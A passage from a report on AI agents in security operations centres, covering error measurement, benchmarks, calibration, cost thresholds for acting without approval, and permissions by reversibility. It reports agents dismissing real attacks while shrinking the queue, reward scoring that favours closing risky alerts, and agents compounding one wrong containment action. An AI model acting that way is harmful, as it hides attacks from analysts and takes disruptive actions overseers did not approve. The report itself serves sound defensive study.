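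Random samples are useful for studying harmless alerts but usually contain too few attacks to study. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 alerts contains one attack on average, and often none. If a sample of 3,000 contains none, the SOC can be about 95% confident that the base rate is below 0.1%, but it can't tell 0.05% from 0.001%. The SOC can get a better estimate by counting confirmed incidents over a year or more, as at the supercomputing centre, and then use the sample to check how many it may have overlooked.

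Precision is easier to measure, because it concerns only the alerts that the agent flags. The SOC can run the agent in shadow mode, in which it records the actions it would take without taking them, and have people investigate every flagged alert. The agent in the earlier example, with 3,000 alerts a day, would flag about 1,070 in a week, of which about 20 would be real. That gives a precision of 1.9% without any estimate of the base rate. It also gives a false positive rate of about 5%, since the agent would flag about 1,050 of some 21,000 harmless alerts. If investigating 1,070 alerts is too much work, a random sample of a few hundred is enough.

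The SOC should keep separate figures for each detection rule, because base rates differ widely between rules. It can also label more alerts where attacks are more likely. Yang and colleagues found that the machines involved in the three most recent attacks stood out for their rare combinations of alerts. A SOC might label one in ten alerts from such machines and one in 1,000 of the rest. When it calculates the overall rates, it would then count each label from the first group ten times and each label from the second 1,000 times.

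Labelling takes longer than reading logs, because the explanation often lies elsewhere in the organisation. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team could not explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling anyone. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up as a test. Labellers should therefore be free to answer "unknown". They should also give their own verdict before they see the agent's.

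### Planting attacks to find misses

Missed attacks are too rare among closed alerts for an audit to find many. A SOC can instead plant attacks whose time and place it knows, either by having staff safely imitate an intruder or by inserting recorded attack events into its logs. It then checks whether a detector raised an alert, whether the agent kept that alert open, and, if the agent closed it, whether the same attack had raised another.

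Those checks need separate results because both the detectors and the agent can miss attacks. If detectors raise alerts for 60% of planted attacks and the agent keeps 95% of those, the SOC catches 57%, but the agent's detection rate is still 95%. More tests make the estimate of that rate more precise. An agent that catches 95 of 100 planted attacks probably has a true detection rate between 89% and 98% for attacks of that kind. The supercomputing centre had only 11 real incidents in four years, too few to provide this precision.

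The SOC must leave planted attacks out of the base rate because they aren't evidence of how common real attacks are. Planted attacks also measure detection only for the techniques that testers thought to plant.

### Why agents dismiss real attacks

Tests on recorded attacks show how well agents judge alerts and where they go wrong. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, contains 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a company network under attack. An alert counts as an attack if it matches an event that the recording's makers marked as part of an attack. There are 225 such alerts, a base rate of 18%.

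The researchers first tried five common agent designs, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest, which allowed three log searches and one answer, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The four more elaborate designs missed more, up to 70.2%.

Records of the investigations point to three causes. First, the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, though it may also mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. One design that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Second, when a model was asked to review its own decision, it introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Third, the agents searched about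 as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although nobody would look at a closed alert again.

The researchers then built a new agent, AIDA, to address these faults. One model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Ordinary software runs the searches and records an empty result as a gap in the evidence. A second model, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third model makes the final decision. It may close an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the search has been thorough. Otherwise it can order another round. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and it made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

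Most of the improvement in detection seems to have come from the new way of gathering evidence. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first model alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding a second model to challenge the first and a third to make the final decision reduced false alarms from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case, the first model classified seven logins in three minutes as a stolen account with 95% confidence. The second model's challenge was that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the third model correctly closed the alert.

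AIDA is much better than the simplest design at closing alerts, but it may be worse for containment. The number of harmless alerts that each one flagged follows from the published scores, and the last column applies the same error rates to a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is real:

| | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
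| **Simplest design** | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | 99% | 38% |
| **AIDA** | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 95% | 8% |

If AIDA isolated a computer for every alert it flagged, it would be wrong about 12 times for each time it was right. The simplest design looks far better, but it produced only one false alarm in the test, which leaves its true false positive rate so uncertain that its precision could be anywhere from about 10% to 96%. A SOC that wants to let an agent contain threats needs a test with many more harmless alerts than this one.

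The benchmark's attacks were also easy to recognise. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that flagged everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nearly all of these 220 alerts came from scanning. AIDA missed four of the five other attack alerts. The 3.1% is therefore evidence that a better procedure can fix specific faults in an agent's reasoning, but only weak evidence that the agent would catch a careful intruder.

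AIDA did almost as well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts. But its results depended heavily on the model. With the same procedure, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts. An organisation that changes its agent's model therefore has to measure the error rates again.

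### What a summary leaves out

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much an agent gains from examining the logs itself. They took half an hour of records from a web server while an intruder explored it, guessed passwords and tried to get in, and another half hour without an attack. Four small models received an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of the most frequent network alerts and addresses. None of the models called the attack malicious in 100 attempts each.

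Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* correctly reports that every model failed to identify the attack. The failure was less serious for two of the models, which answered "uncertain" at least 99% of the time. That was a reasonable answer to such a thin summary, and in a SOC it would send the case to a person. Gemma 3 was the dangerous model because it called everything harmless, whether or not there had been an attack. Qwen3 called the attack harmless in 35% of its attempts.

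Eilertsen and colleagues then divided the work into steps. The model first chose up to four prepared database queries, could write one more, and picked keywords to search for in the text logs. Ordinary software checked and ran the queries. The model summarised the results, and in a separate request the same model either gave a verdict or asked for one more round. With this process, the models recognised the attack in 81% to 100% of attempts, 93% on average. The searches had found 286 failed logins for one user that were missing from the original summary, so the models improved at least partly because they had better evidence.

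On the harmless half hour, the models wrongly reported an attack in only 2 of 400 attempts. But GPT-5-mini, which had caught the attack every time, answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its attempts. On these results, it would miss no attacks but would save analysts no work. Repeating a case shows how consistently a model handles it, but not how the model would handle other cases. Because the study used only one attack and one harmless period, it gives no detection rate or false positive rate that a SOC could use.

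### How a model lost attacks while clearing the queue

Canale tested whole chains of detection, from raw events to the analysts' queue. He simulated a company with 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation included 26 types of attack, among them stolen sessions, data theft and staff abusing their access. It also included harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. The results are probably optimistic, because every simulated system kept complete logs that software could link together, which few real companies can match.

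In the simulation where correlation software had found 39 of 73 attacks, Canale let a language model close any alert that it judged harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7:

| | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| **Gemini 3.1 flash-lite** | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| **Gemini 4** | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found. A manager who looked only at the length of the queue would not have seen that these attacks were missed.

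Canale's remedy was a fixed policy that limits which alerts the model may close. Ordinary software gives each alert a risk score. Rare and severe signals, and alerts that score 0.9 or more, go straight to analysts. The model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations with this policy and improved correlation, detectors found 127 attacks. Analysts received 102 of them regardless of the model's decisions, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. The model still cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It lost four attacks in three new simulations, so the policy greatly reduced the danger without removing it.

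Much of the improvement came from better correlation. In one of the first three simulations, the same model kept 67% of all attacks with the improved alerts and 37% with the old ones. Better correlation raised several alerts for the same attack, so one wrong closure no longer hid it. Canale estimates that without the limits on closing alerts, the model would have lost four more attacks in those three simulations. Organisations that can't improve their detectors can expect less from the policy alone.

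### Why stated confidence is not a probability

Many agents state how confident they are in a verdict. A rule such as "isolate the laptop if confidence exceeds 90%" makes sense only if that number is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts stated with 90% confidence are correct. Language models generate the number the same way they generate the rest of their text, and it is not guaranteed to match how often their verdicts are correct.

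A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and a harmless case as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models in Canale's tests scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one was no better than a constant 50%. The small models he trained himself output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because every training example contained that number. The rule that a model needed 0.9 confidence to close an alert therefore had no effect on them, and one missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

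A SOC can check calibration by grouping past verdicts by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. Canale suggests calculating confidence instead of taking it from the model's text, for example by using the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and then adjusting it on labelled alerts held out from training. He did not test this.

A calibrated probability becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose an agent's "90%" is accurate in a test where 57% of alerts are real, as in one of Canale's simulations. The agent's evidence raises the odds that an alert is real from about 1.3 to 1 to 9 to 1, multiplying them by about 6.8. In a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is real, the same evidence raises the odds to about 6.8 to 999, a probability of 0.7%. If the agent still reports 90%, its estimate is more than 100 times too high.

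### Unfamiliar attacks and ageing thresholds

Error rates also depend on whether the test includes types of attack that the system was not tuned for. Canale had written 16 of his attack types when he tuned the detection rules, and he added the other ten afterwards. The complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17%). The combined detection rate of 61% describes neither group. Most of the drop occurred before the language model stage, because the rules had never been adjusted to the new types. When a SOC plants attacks to test its system, people who did not help to tune the system should choose some of them.

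Training a model on past cases can widen the gap between its error rates on familiar and new attacks. One small model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar attacks and 36% of those from new types. Canale then trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts, and in six attempts the error rate on new types rose to between 43% and 86%. The rewards may explain the increase. The model gained a point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing an attack, while passing an alert to an analyst earned half a point for an attack and nothing for a false alarm. Under this scoring, the model expects a higher reward from closing any alert it gives less than a 40% chance of being an attack, even though an alert with a 39% chance would be one of the most urgent of the day in a SOC.

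Attackers can also influence the evidence that an agent reads, so error rates from the laboratory are a best case.

A fixed threshold can produce a higher false positive rate on new files. Canale trained a program to recognise malicious software on three months of real samples and set its threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files. When he applied it to the following eleven months of samples, the false positive rate was 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The usual measure of the program's quality did not reveal the increase, because the program still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. Another classifier wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar development tools and 29.9% of those built with tools it had not seen before.

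Drift of this size would sharply reduce a containment agent's precision. In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, the agent had a precision of 49% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision falls to 21% at a rate of 0.35% and to 13% at 0.62%. An organisation that approved the agent expecting about half of its actions to be right would then find that about seven in eight were wrong.

Published results rarely reveal such changes. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI alert screening and found that only a few had tested their systems in working SOCs. They recommend training filters on older alerts, testing them on later ones and reporting how performance declines over time. Tests that mix old and new alerts at random hide the decline.

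Between full measurements, a SOC can track the share of alerts the agent flags each week. At a low base rate, nearly all flagged alerts are false, so a steady rise in the share flagged usually means the false positive rate is rising. If that happens, someone should label a new sample before the agent continues to act alone.

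## Setting the level of certainty at which acting beats asking

Once an organisation knows how often its agent's alarms are right, it has to decide how often they must be right for the agent to act without asking. That depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how much damage an attacker could do while a person considers the case. A SOC can put a rough monetary value on both. These values give a threshold probability of attack, above which the agent should act at once and below which it should ask.

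### The threshold rule

The rule needs three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the case is a real attack
- *H*, the harm of acting on a harmless case
- *B*, the damage an attacker would do while a person decides

Assume for now that the action stops the attack completely and that the person always decides correctly. If the agent acts at once, the organisation loses H when the case is harmless and nothing when it is real, so its expected loss is (1 − p)H. If the agent asks first, the organisation loses B when the case is real and nothing when it is harmless, so its expected loss is pB. Acting is therefore better when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

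p > H / (H + B)

Here are two cases with invented prices:

| | Isolating a laptop | Cutting off a payment server |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm if the case is harmless (H)** | $300 | $400,000 |
| **Damage during the review (B)** | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| **Threshold** | 1.5% | 80% |

Stopping one attack early on the laptop makes up for up to 67 wrongful isolations, while it takes four correct shutdowns of the server to make up for a single wrongful one.

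In the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, 1.9% of the agent's alarms were real, which is just enough to justify isolating a laptop without asking first. If every alarm concerned a laptop, isolating them all would prevent about $57,000 of damage a day, but it would cost about $45,000 in lost work and wrongly cut off about 150 people. On the payment server, acting on evidence this weak would cost about $390,000 more per alarm than asking.

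The laptop result is sensitive to the estimate of B. If B were $15,000 instead of $20,000, the agent would do more harm than good. The server result is more robust, because even if B were four times as high, the threshold would be 50%. Rough prices are therefore good enough for some decisions but not others, and a SOC can tell which by trying a low and a high estimate.

Managers can set the threshold without dollar figures, since only the ratio of H to B matters. They could decide how many wrongful isolations they would accept to stop one real attack a couple of hours earlier. If they would accept 50, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

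The rule applies to each kind of alert separately, and an overall average can hide actions that lose money. In the same SOC, about 83% of the agent's alarms were real for the detection rule that fires ten times a day, compared with 0.6% for all other alerts. Isolating laptops only for alarms from that detection rule would gain about $38,000 a day, with one wrongful isolation every two or three days. Isolating them for the other alarms would lose about $26,000 a day and cause nearly all the wrongful isolations. Letting the agent act alone only on that detection rule would gain more than three times as much as letting it act on everything it flags.

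### Adding the cost and the mistakes of review

Asking also takes up an analyst's time. If a review costs R, escalation costs pB + R, and the threshold falls to (H − R) / (H + B). A 75-minute investigation at $80 an hour costs $100, which lowers the laptop's threshold from 1.5% to 1.0% and leaves the server's at 80%. For an action that only makes an employee log in again, R could be greater than H, meaning the review would cost more than a mistaken action.

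In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues describe a similar calculation in credit card fraud. Card companies call the cost of investigating a suspicious payment the challenge cost. If the payment is smaller than that, they let it through and accept the possible loss.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let m be the chance that the reviewer dismisses a real attack, which then does further damage L, and let w be the chance that the reviewer approves the action in a harmless case. The threshold becomes:

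p > ((1 − w)H − R) / ((1 − w)H + B + mL)

Both kinds of mistake lower the threshold because they make asking less useful. If the reviewer of the payment server is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and a dismissed attack does a further $1 million of damage, the threshold falls from 80% to 64%.

These adjustments assume that nobody reviews the case after the agent acts. If an analyst checks every isolation afterwards, the SOC spends analyst time on the review either way. An analyst who would have dismissed the attack beforehand may also reconnect the attacker's machine afterwards. If the later review takes as much time and is as error-prone as the earlier one, the extra terms cancel and the threshold returns to H / (H + B), where H now covers the harm up to the end of the review. A SOC that plans to check every action should therefore not count saved analyst time as a benefit of letting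 the agent act.

The threshold is higher when an action stops only part of the damage. For example, an intruder who has stolen a second password can continue from another machine after the agent isolates the laptop. If isolation prevents only half of the $20,000 in damage, the laptop's threshold rises to 2.9%, and the agent's 1.9% certainty is no longer enough to justify acting without asking.

### Why wrongful actions also need a cap

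The threshold rule treats every mistake as a separate loss of the same size. But 150 wrongful isolations in one day can do more than 150 times the harm of one. The help desk can reconnect only a limited number of people an hour, so the rest wait longer and lose more work. In the example, the gain disappears once the average harm rises from $300 to $380.

Mistakes also come in batches. If a software update on every laptop resembles an intrusion, the agent may isolate hundreds of machines in a morning for the same mistaken reason. Precision averaged over ordinary weeks does not reflect this risk. The people who lose their connection are rarely the people who set the threshold. If they are cut off for no reason often enough, they will press to have the agent switched off, even for the cases it handles well.

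A SOC should therefore decide how many wrongful actions it can tolerate and apply that limit along with the threshold. If the SOC in the example accepted five wrongful isolations a day, the agent would need a false positive rate of about 0.17%. With the same detection rate, its precision would be about 36%, far above the 1.5% that the threshold rule requires for a laptop.

The SOC learns which actions were wrong only after investigating them, so the limit that software enforces has to count all actions. For example, the agent might isolate at most five laptops an hour and escalate any further cases. An attacker could use decoys to exhaust that limit, much as the attacks described by Lee and colleagues overload a detector with malicious traffic so that it loses track of the real intrusion. A real attack on many machines would also reach the limit. When the agent reaches it, it should page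 someone immediately instead of adding the remaining cases to the ordinary queue.

### Earlier ways of pricing a response

Security researchers weighed these costs long before language models. Lee and colleagues gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. An intruder gaining full control of a machine had a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 to 60, while a scan for weaknesses had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 to 7. They also scaled costs by the importance of the target, from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. Their system responded only if the damage cost exceeded the response cost, and otherwise logged the attack. They added a penalty for false alarms because responding to one disrupts legitimate work. This penalty plus the response cost corresponds to H.

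Lee and colleagues tested six detection models on simulated military network traffic from a 1998 DARPA evaluation. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units. A perfect detector that responded only when an attack's damage would exceed the cost of responding would have reduced this to 24,046. The models achieved 71% to 79% of that saving when they responded to everything they detected, and 88% to 96% when they ignored attacks that would do less damage than a response would cost. The model with the fewest errors did not have the lowest total cost, because the total depended on which attacks a model missed. The researchers caution that the results depend on the mix of attacks in the test.

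Their scale also shows why a machine's importance alone does not determine whether an agent may act on it. If a firewall is five times as important as a workstation, the damage from an attack and the harm of a wrongful action may both be five times as high, in which case the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises only if H grows faster than B, as happens with the payment server.

Lee and colleagues warn that trying to turn every factor into dollars and probabilities is usually misleading, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. Their rule leaves out probability and uses the costs of the attack that the detector reports, as though the report were certain to be right.

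Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the probability back in. They define C as the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. With the base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, responding to an alarm pays when:

C × b × d > (1 − b) × f

This is the same as requiring a precision above 1 / (1 + C), so it is the threshold rule with C in place of B / H. When C is 500, the required precision is only 0.2%.

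They applied this to a day of the DARPA traffic, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. The best of one detector's five settings caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%. About 24% of its alarms would have been real, so responding to them was clearly worthwhile. If fewer than about one session in 15 million had been an intrusion, the cheapest policy would have been to ignore every alarm. If more than 0.71% had been, the cheapest policy would have been to treat every session as an intrusion, and the detector would have had no value.

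The best setting also depends on the base rate and on how much harm false alarms and missed intrusions do. As intrusions become more common, it makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to catch more of them. By the same reasoning, an agent can require little evidence before isolating a laptop and much more before acting on a server.

However, a SOC can't use C to decide when an agent should act alone. Ulvila and Gaffney compare responding with not responding, so their cost of a miss includes all the damage an intruder does while undetected. An agent that asks only delays the response, which costs B. If a SOC used the full cost of a breach, say $1 million, as B for the laptop, the threshold would fall to 0.03%. In the example, 0.1% of all alerts are real, so any alert would exceed that threshold before the agent had examined it. The agent would isolate a laptop for each of the 3,000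 alerts a day.

### Waiting for another signal

After an alert arrives, an agent can wait before choosing between acting and asking. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan (2008) started from the base-rate problem and studied how long a system should wait before it acts on a signal. During the wait, more signals can arrive and raise the probability of an attack.

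They worked out the waiting time that minimises expected cost, allowing for how each decision affects later ones. Because this is hard to calculate in practice, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations it performed much like the optimal policy and better than common policies, including acting after a fixed number of signals. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers waiting time together with the detector's sensitivity, because a SOC can adjust both.

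Waiting for more independent alarms raises the example agent's precision from 1.9% after one alarm to 27% after two and 87% after three. One alarm is therefore enough for it to act on the laptop, and three are enough for the payment server. If an independent check with the same error rates finds nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 19, which cancels out one alarm.

Suppose the agent has two alarms about the server and can make a third check in five minutes. Shutting the server down now has an expected cost of about $294,000, because the case is probably harmless. If an attacker would do $100,000 of damage spread evenly over a 130-minute review, waiting five minutes has an expected cost of about $1,000. Waiting is better unless the attacker can do most of the damage in those five minutes.

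Repeated alerts from one rule are rarely independent. A nightly backup may trigger the same rule every minute until it finishes, so while it waits, an agent should check a different source, such as the backup schedule.

### How fast attackers move

The best argument for letting agents act alone is that attackers have become too fast for people to stop. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for detecting and removing threats at machine speed. Google Cloud (2026) states that attackers' speed makes "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete".

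Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell detection or response services. They have an interest in showing that attacks are fast, but they also investigate many break-ins. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures how soon the criminals who break in hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. It reports how long intruders take to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on most corporate Windows networks. Huntress (2026), which protects more than 230,000 organisations, tracks the time to ransom. When Microsoft extended its automatic containment product, it estimated from dozens of cases how long analysts have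 once an attacker starts to deploy ransomware.

| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) | Mandiant |
| First access to a second machine | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike |
| First access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos |
| Time to ransom | 20 hours (average) | Huntress |
| Start of attack to data theft | about 79 hours | Sophos |
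| Ransomware deployment to the end of useful response | under 20 minutes | Microsoft |

Some attacks are much faster than these typical times. The quickest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), one group that tricks employees by telephone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. It did not need to move to a second machine because the account already gave it access to the company's cloud applications.

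The 22-second figure is the most striking but the least relevant to B. Mandiant's comparable figure for 2022 was more than eight hours, but the drop mostly reflects a change in how criminals cooperate. The group that breaks in now often installs the next group's tools during the initial infection instead of selling the access later. The second group then uses the access "on their own timeline", so the damage may come much later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The 22-second figure therefore does not fully support Google Cloud's conclusion about human triage.

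Other attacks have become slower. Huntress found that the average time to ransom rose from 17 to 20 hours as criminals spent longer looking for valuable data to steal. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time intruders remained undetected rose from 11 to 14 days. For espionage and for North Korean workers who obtain jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days.

These slower times do not prove that people can respond in time, because most are measured from first access, while B depends on what happens after the alert. Sophos found that data theft occurred about 79 hours into an attack but less than two hours before anyone detected it. If the first alert that anyone notices comes when an intruder begins to encrypt files, the SOC has Microsoft's 20 minutes to respond, even if the intruder spent the previous 20 hours exploring.

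### When human approval comes too late

By Kohgadai's figures, a SOC takes about 130 minutes on average to pick up and investigate an alert. An intruder with an average breakout time would have reached a second machine about 100 minutes before the investigation ended. Each new machine gives the attacker more passwords to steal and the SOC more to contain. Mandiant says that stopping an attack while it affects a single system works much better than trying to recover later. It found that 30% of ransomware operations began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024, and advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

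Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours, so a request for approval will often arrive when few people are there to answer it. Attackers' preference for those hours is weaker than the figure suggests, because about 70% of the week falls outside Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m.

This argument is strong when the attacker can do a lot of damage between the moment the agent could act and the moment a person would. That amount is B, and it varies enormously between attacks. The following table keeps the earlier values of H and changes only B, again with invented prices:

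| What the attacker is doing | B | Threshold for isolating the laptop | Threshold for cutting off the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying quietly for months | $500 | 38% | 99.9% |
| Preparing to spread | $20,000 | 1.5% | 95% |
| Deploying ransomware | $2,000,000 | 0.015% | 17% |

The argument from speed holds even for the server when ransomware is already spreading. Few harmless activities encrypt thousands of files within minutes while someone deletes the backups, so the evidence may also be strong enough to clear a 17% threshold. A two-hour review makes little difference when a spy has already been inside for 122 days, and isolating a single machine too early can warn the spy before the SOC has found the other compromised machines.

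The argument also fails when the attack finishes before the agent's investigation does. If an intruder copies the data in four minutes and the agent needs five to investigate, neither acting nor asking can prevent the theft. Acting can then prevent only what the attacker would do next.

The agent often doesn't know which kind of attacker is behind an alert, so B must be an average over all the attacks that could have caused it. A few fast attacks can dominate that average. If 99 out of 100 attacks behind an alert would do $500 of damage during the review, and one fast attack would do $2 million, the average is about $20,500, nearly all of it from the fast attack. The argument from speed can therefore hold even if the median time is long, but a record of 27 seconds doesn't establish it unless the SOC knows how common such attacks are among its own alerts.

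Faster attacks raise B without making any particular alert more likely to be real. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day but send customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike also reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, because intruders used valid passwords and approved applications that blend in with normal work. Faster attacks can therefore come with weaker evidence. The example agent has a precision of 1.9%, so it would be justified in cutting off the payment server only if an attacker would otherwise do about $21 million of damage during the review.

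A SOC can also reduce B by answering faster. If someone on call decided every containment request within five minutes, and damage built up evenly over time, B for the laptop would fall from $20,000 to about $770. The threshold would rise from 1.5% to 28%, and the agent should ask about most of the cases it would otherwise have acted on. But the example agent would send about 153 requests a day, and answering them would take more than 12 hours of work. Whoever was on call would also have only five minutes for a case that normally takes 75. Fast approval is realistic only if the agent asks rarely, which again requires a low false positive rate.

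## Sorting response actions by reversibility and reach

Cutting off the payment server by mistake costs more than a thousand times as much as isolating a laptop by mistake. The harm from a mistaken action depends largely on its reversibility and reach. Reversibility covers how fully and quickly someone can undo the action, and who has to do it. Reach is how many systems and people one action, or one repeated mistake, affects. A SOC can assess both before any alert arrives and write them into the agent's permissions.

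### Four questions about undoing an action

An action isn't safely reversible just because the product has a button to undo it. A SOC should ask:

1. Can someone restore the former state?
2. How long does that take?
3. What does the organisation lose in the meantime?
4. Does the way of undoing the action still work after the action?

Quarantining a suspicious file moves it to a protected folder, and an administrator can later put it back unchanged. If the file is deleted instead, the administrator can restore only the last backup, which lacks any later changes.

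The time to undo an action includes the time to notice the mistake. Reconnecting an isolated laptop takes seconds once an analyst gives the command. But the employee first has to realise why the network has gone, reach the help desk and persuade someone that the alert was harmless, which could take until Monday if the laptop was isolated on a Friday evening.

The harm of a wrongful action is roughly the loss per hour multiplied by the hours until recovery, plus any permanent loss. The $300 harm from wrongly isolating a laptop, for example, could be four hours of lost work at $75 an hour. If the help desk reconnected people within an hour, the harm would fall to $75 and the threshold for acting would fall from 1.5% to 0.4%. If recovery took three working days, the harm would rise to $1,800 and the threshold to 8.3%. An agent whose alarms are right 1.9% of the time could justifiably isolate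 laptops if recovery took four hours, but not if it took three days.

Some response actions disable the means of undoing them, which is easy to overlook. EDR software that isolates a laptop usually keeps one connection open to its own management server, so an analyst can release the laptop remotely. If the agent switches off the laptop's network adapter instead, the release command can't reach it and a technician has to visit. Disabling an administrator's account may lock out the person who would have corrected the mistake. Isolating the server that checks passwords may stop everyone from logging in, including the staff who would reconnect it. The only reliable way to find such problems is to let the agent carry out the action in a drill and have the staff on duty undo it.

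Some actions can expire automatically. A firewall can lift a block after four hours unless an analyst extends it, which limits the harm from a mistaken block even if nobody notices it. But expiry also lets a real attacker back in, so the software should warn an analyst well beforehand. Expiry is wrong for some other actions, such as quarantining a phishing email, because the email would land in someone's inbox when the quarantine ended.

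### Why one agent's mistakes repeat

Some single actions have a wide reach. Blocking an internet address at the company's firewall affects everyone who uses the services behind that address. Isolating a laptop affects one person, but an agent that isolates a thousand laptops can do as much damage.

An agent's mistakes are correlated because it applies the same model and instructions to every case. If it mistakes a software update for an intrusion on one laptop, it is likely to do the same on every other laptop that receives the update. Twenty analysts would probably disagree about some of the laptops, and after a few identical alerts somebody would call the IT department. An agent that handles each alert separately can't spot the pattern unless engineers give it a record of its other cases.

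Suppose an update reaches 1,000 laptops and sets off an alert on each. The agent wrongly flags 5% of such alerts, and the help desk can reconnect 20 laptops an hour:

| | Each verdict is independent | All 1,000 verdicts are the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Laptops wrongly isolated** | About 50 | 1,000 with a probability of 5%, otherwise none |
| **Average number** | 50 | 50 |
| **Time to reconnect them all** | About 2.5 hours | 50 hours, if it happens |
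| **Average working time lost** | About 65 hours | About 1,250 hours |

The false positive rate and the average number of mistakes are the same in both columns, but the correlated mistakes waste nearly 20 times as much working time because so many people wait in the same queue. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases.

Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* makes the same point about language models, warning that one invented finding could set off harmful actions on thousands of computers at once. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes agents that make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions based on it. For instance, an agent might isolate a laptop, mistake the resulting loss of monitoring data for an attacker disabling the monitoring, and lock the employee's account as well.

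A SOC can limit an agent's actions by cause and by group, as well as by number per hour. The agent could pause after three isolations triggered by the same program or rule, so that a person checks the common cause once. The SOC could also bar the agent from isolating more than one of several servers that do the same job.

### Default permissions for common actions

The following defaults suit an ordinary office network. The times are rough estimates, which a SOC should replace with results from its own drills.

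| Action | Harm if wrong | Time to undo | Reach | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add a note to a case** | May mislead an analyst | Seconds | One case | Act |
| **Quarantine an email** | A message arrives late | Minutes | One mailbox | Act |
| **End a login session** | The user logs in again and may lose unsaved work | A minute | One person | Act |
| **Block an outside address** | A website or business partner becomes unreachable | Minutes | Everyone who uses it | Act with automatic expiry |
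| **Lock an employee's account** | One person can't work | Minutes to a day | One person | Act with automatic expiry |
| **Isolate a laptop** | One person can't work | Minutes to days | One person | Act with automatic expiry |
| **Isolate a server** | A service stops | Hours, including checks and restarts | Up to the whole company | Ask |
| **Disable an administrator** | Repairs stop, perhaps including this one | Minutes, or days if no other administrator can log in | Every system the person manages | Ask |
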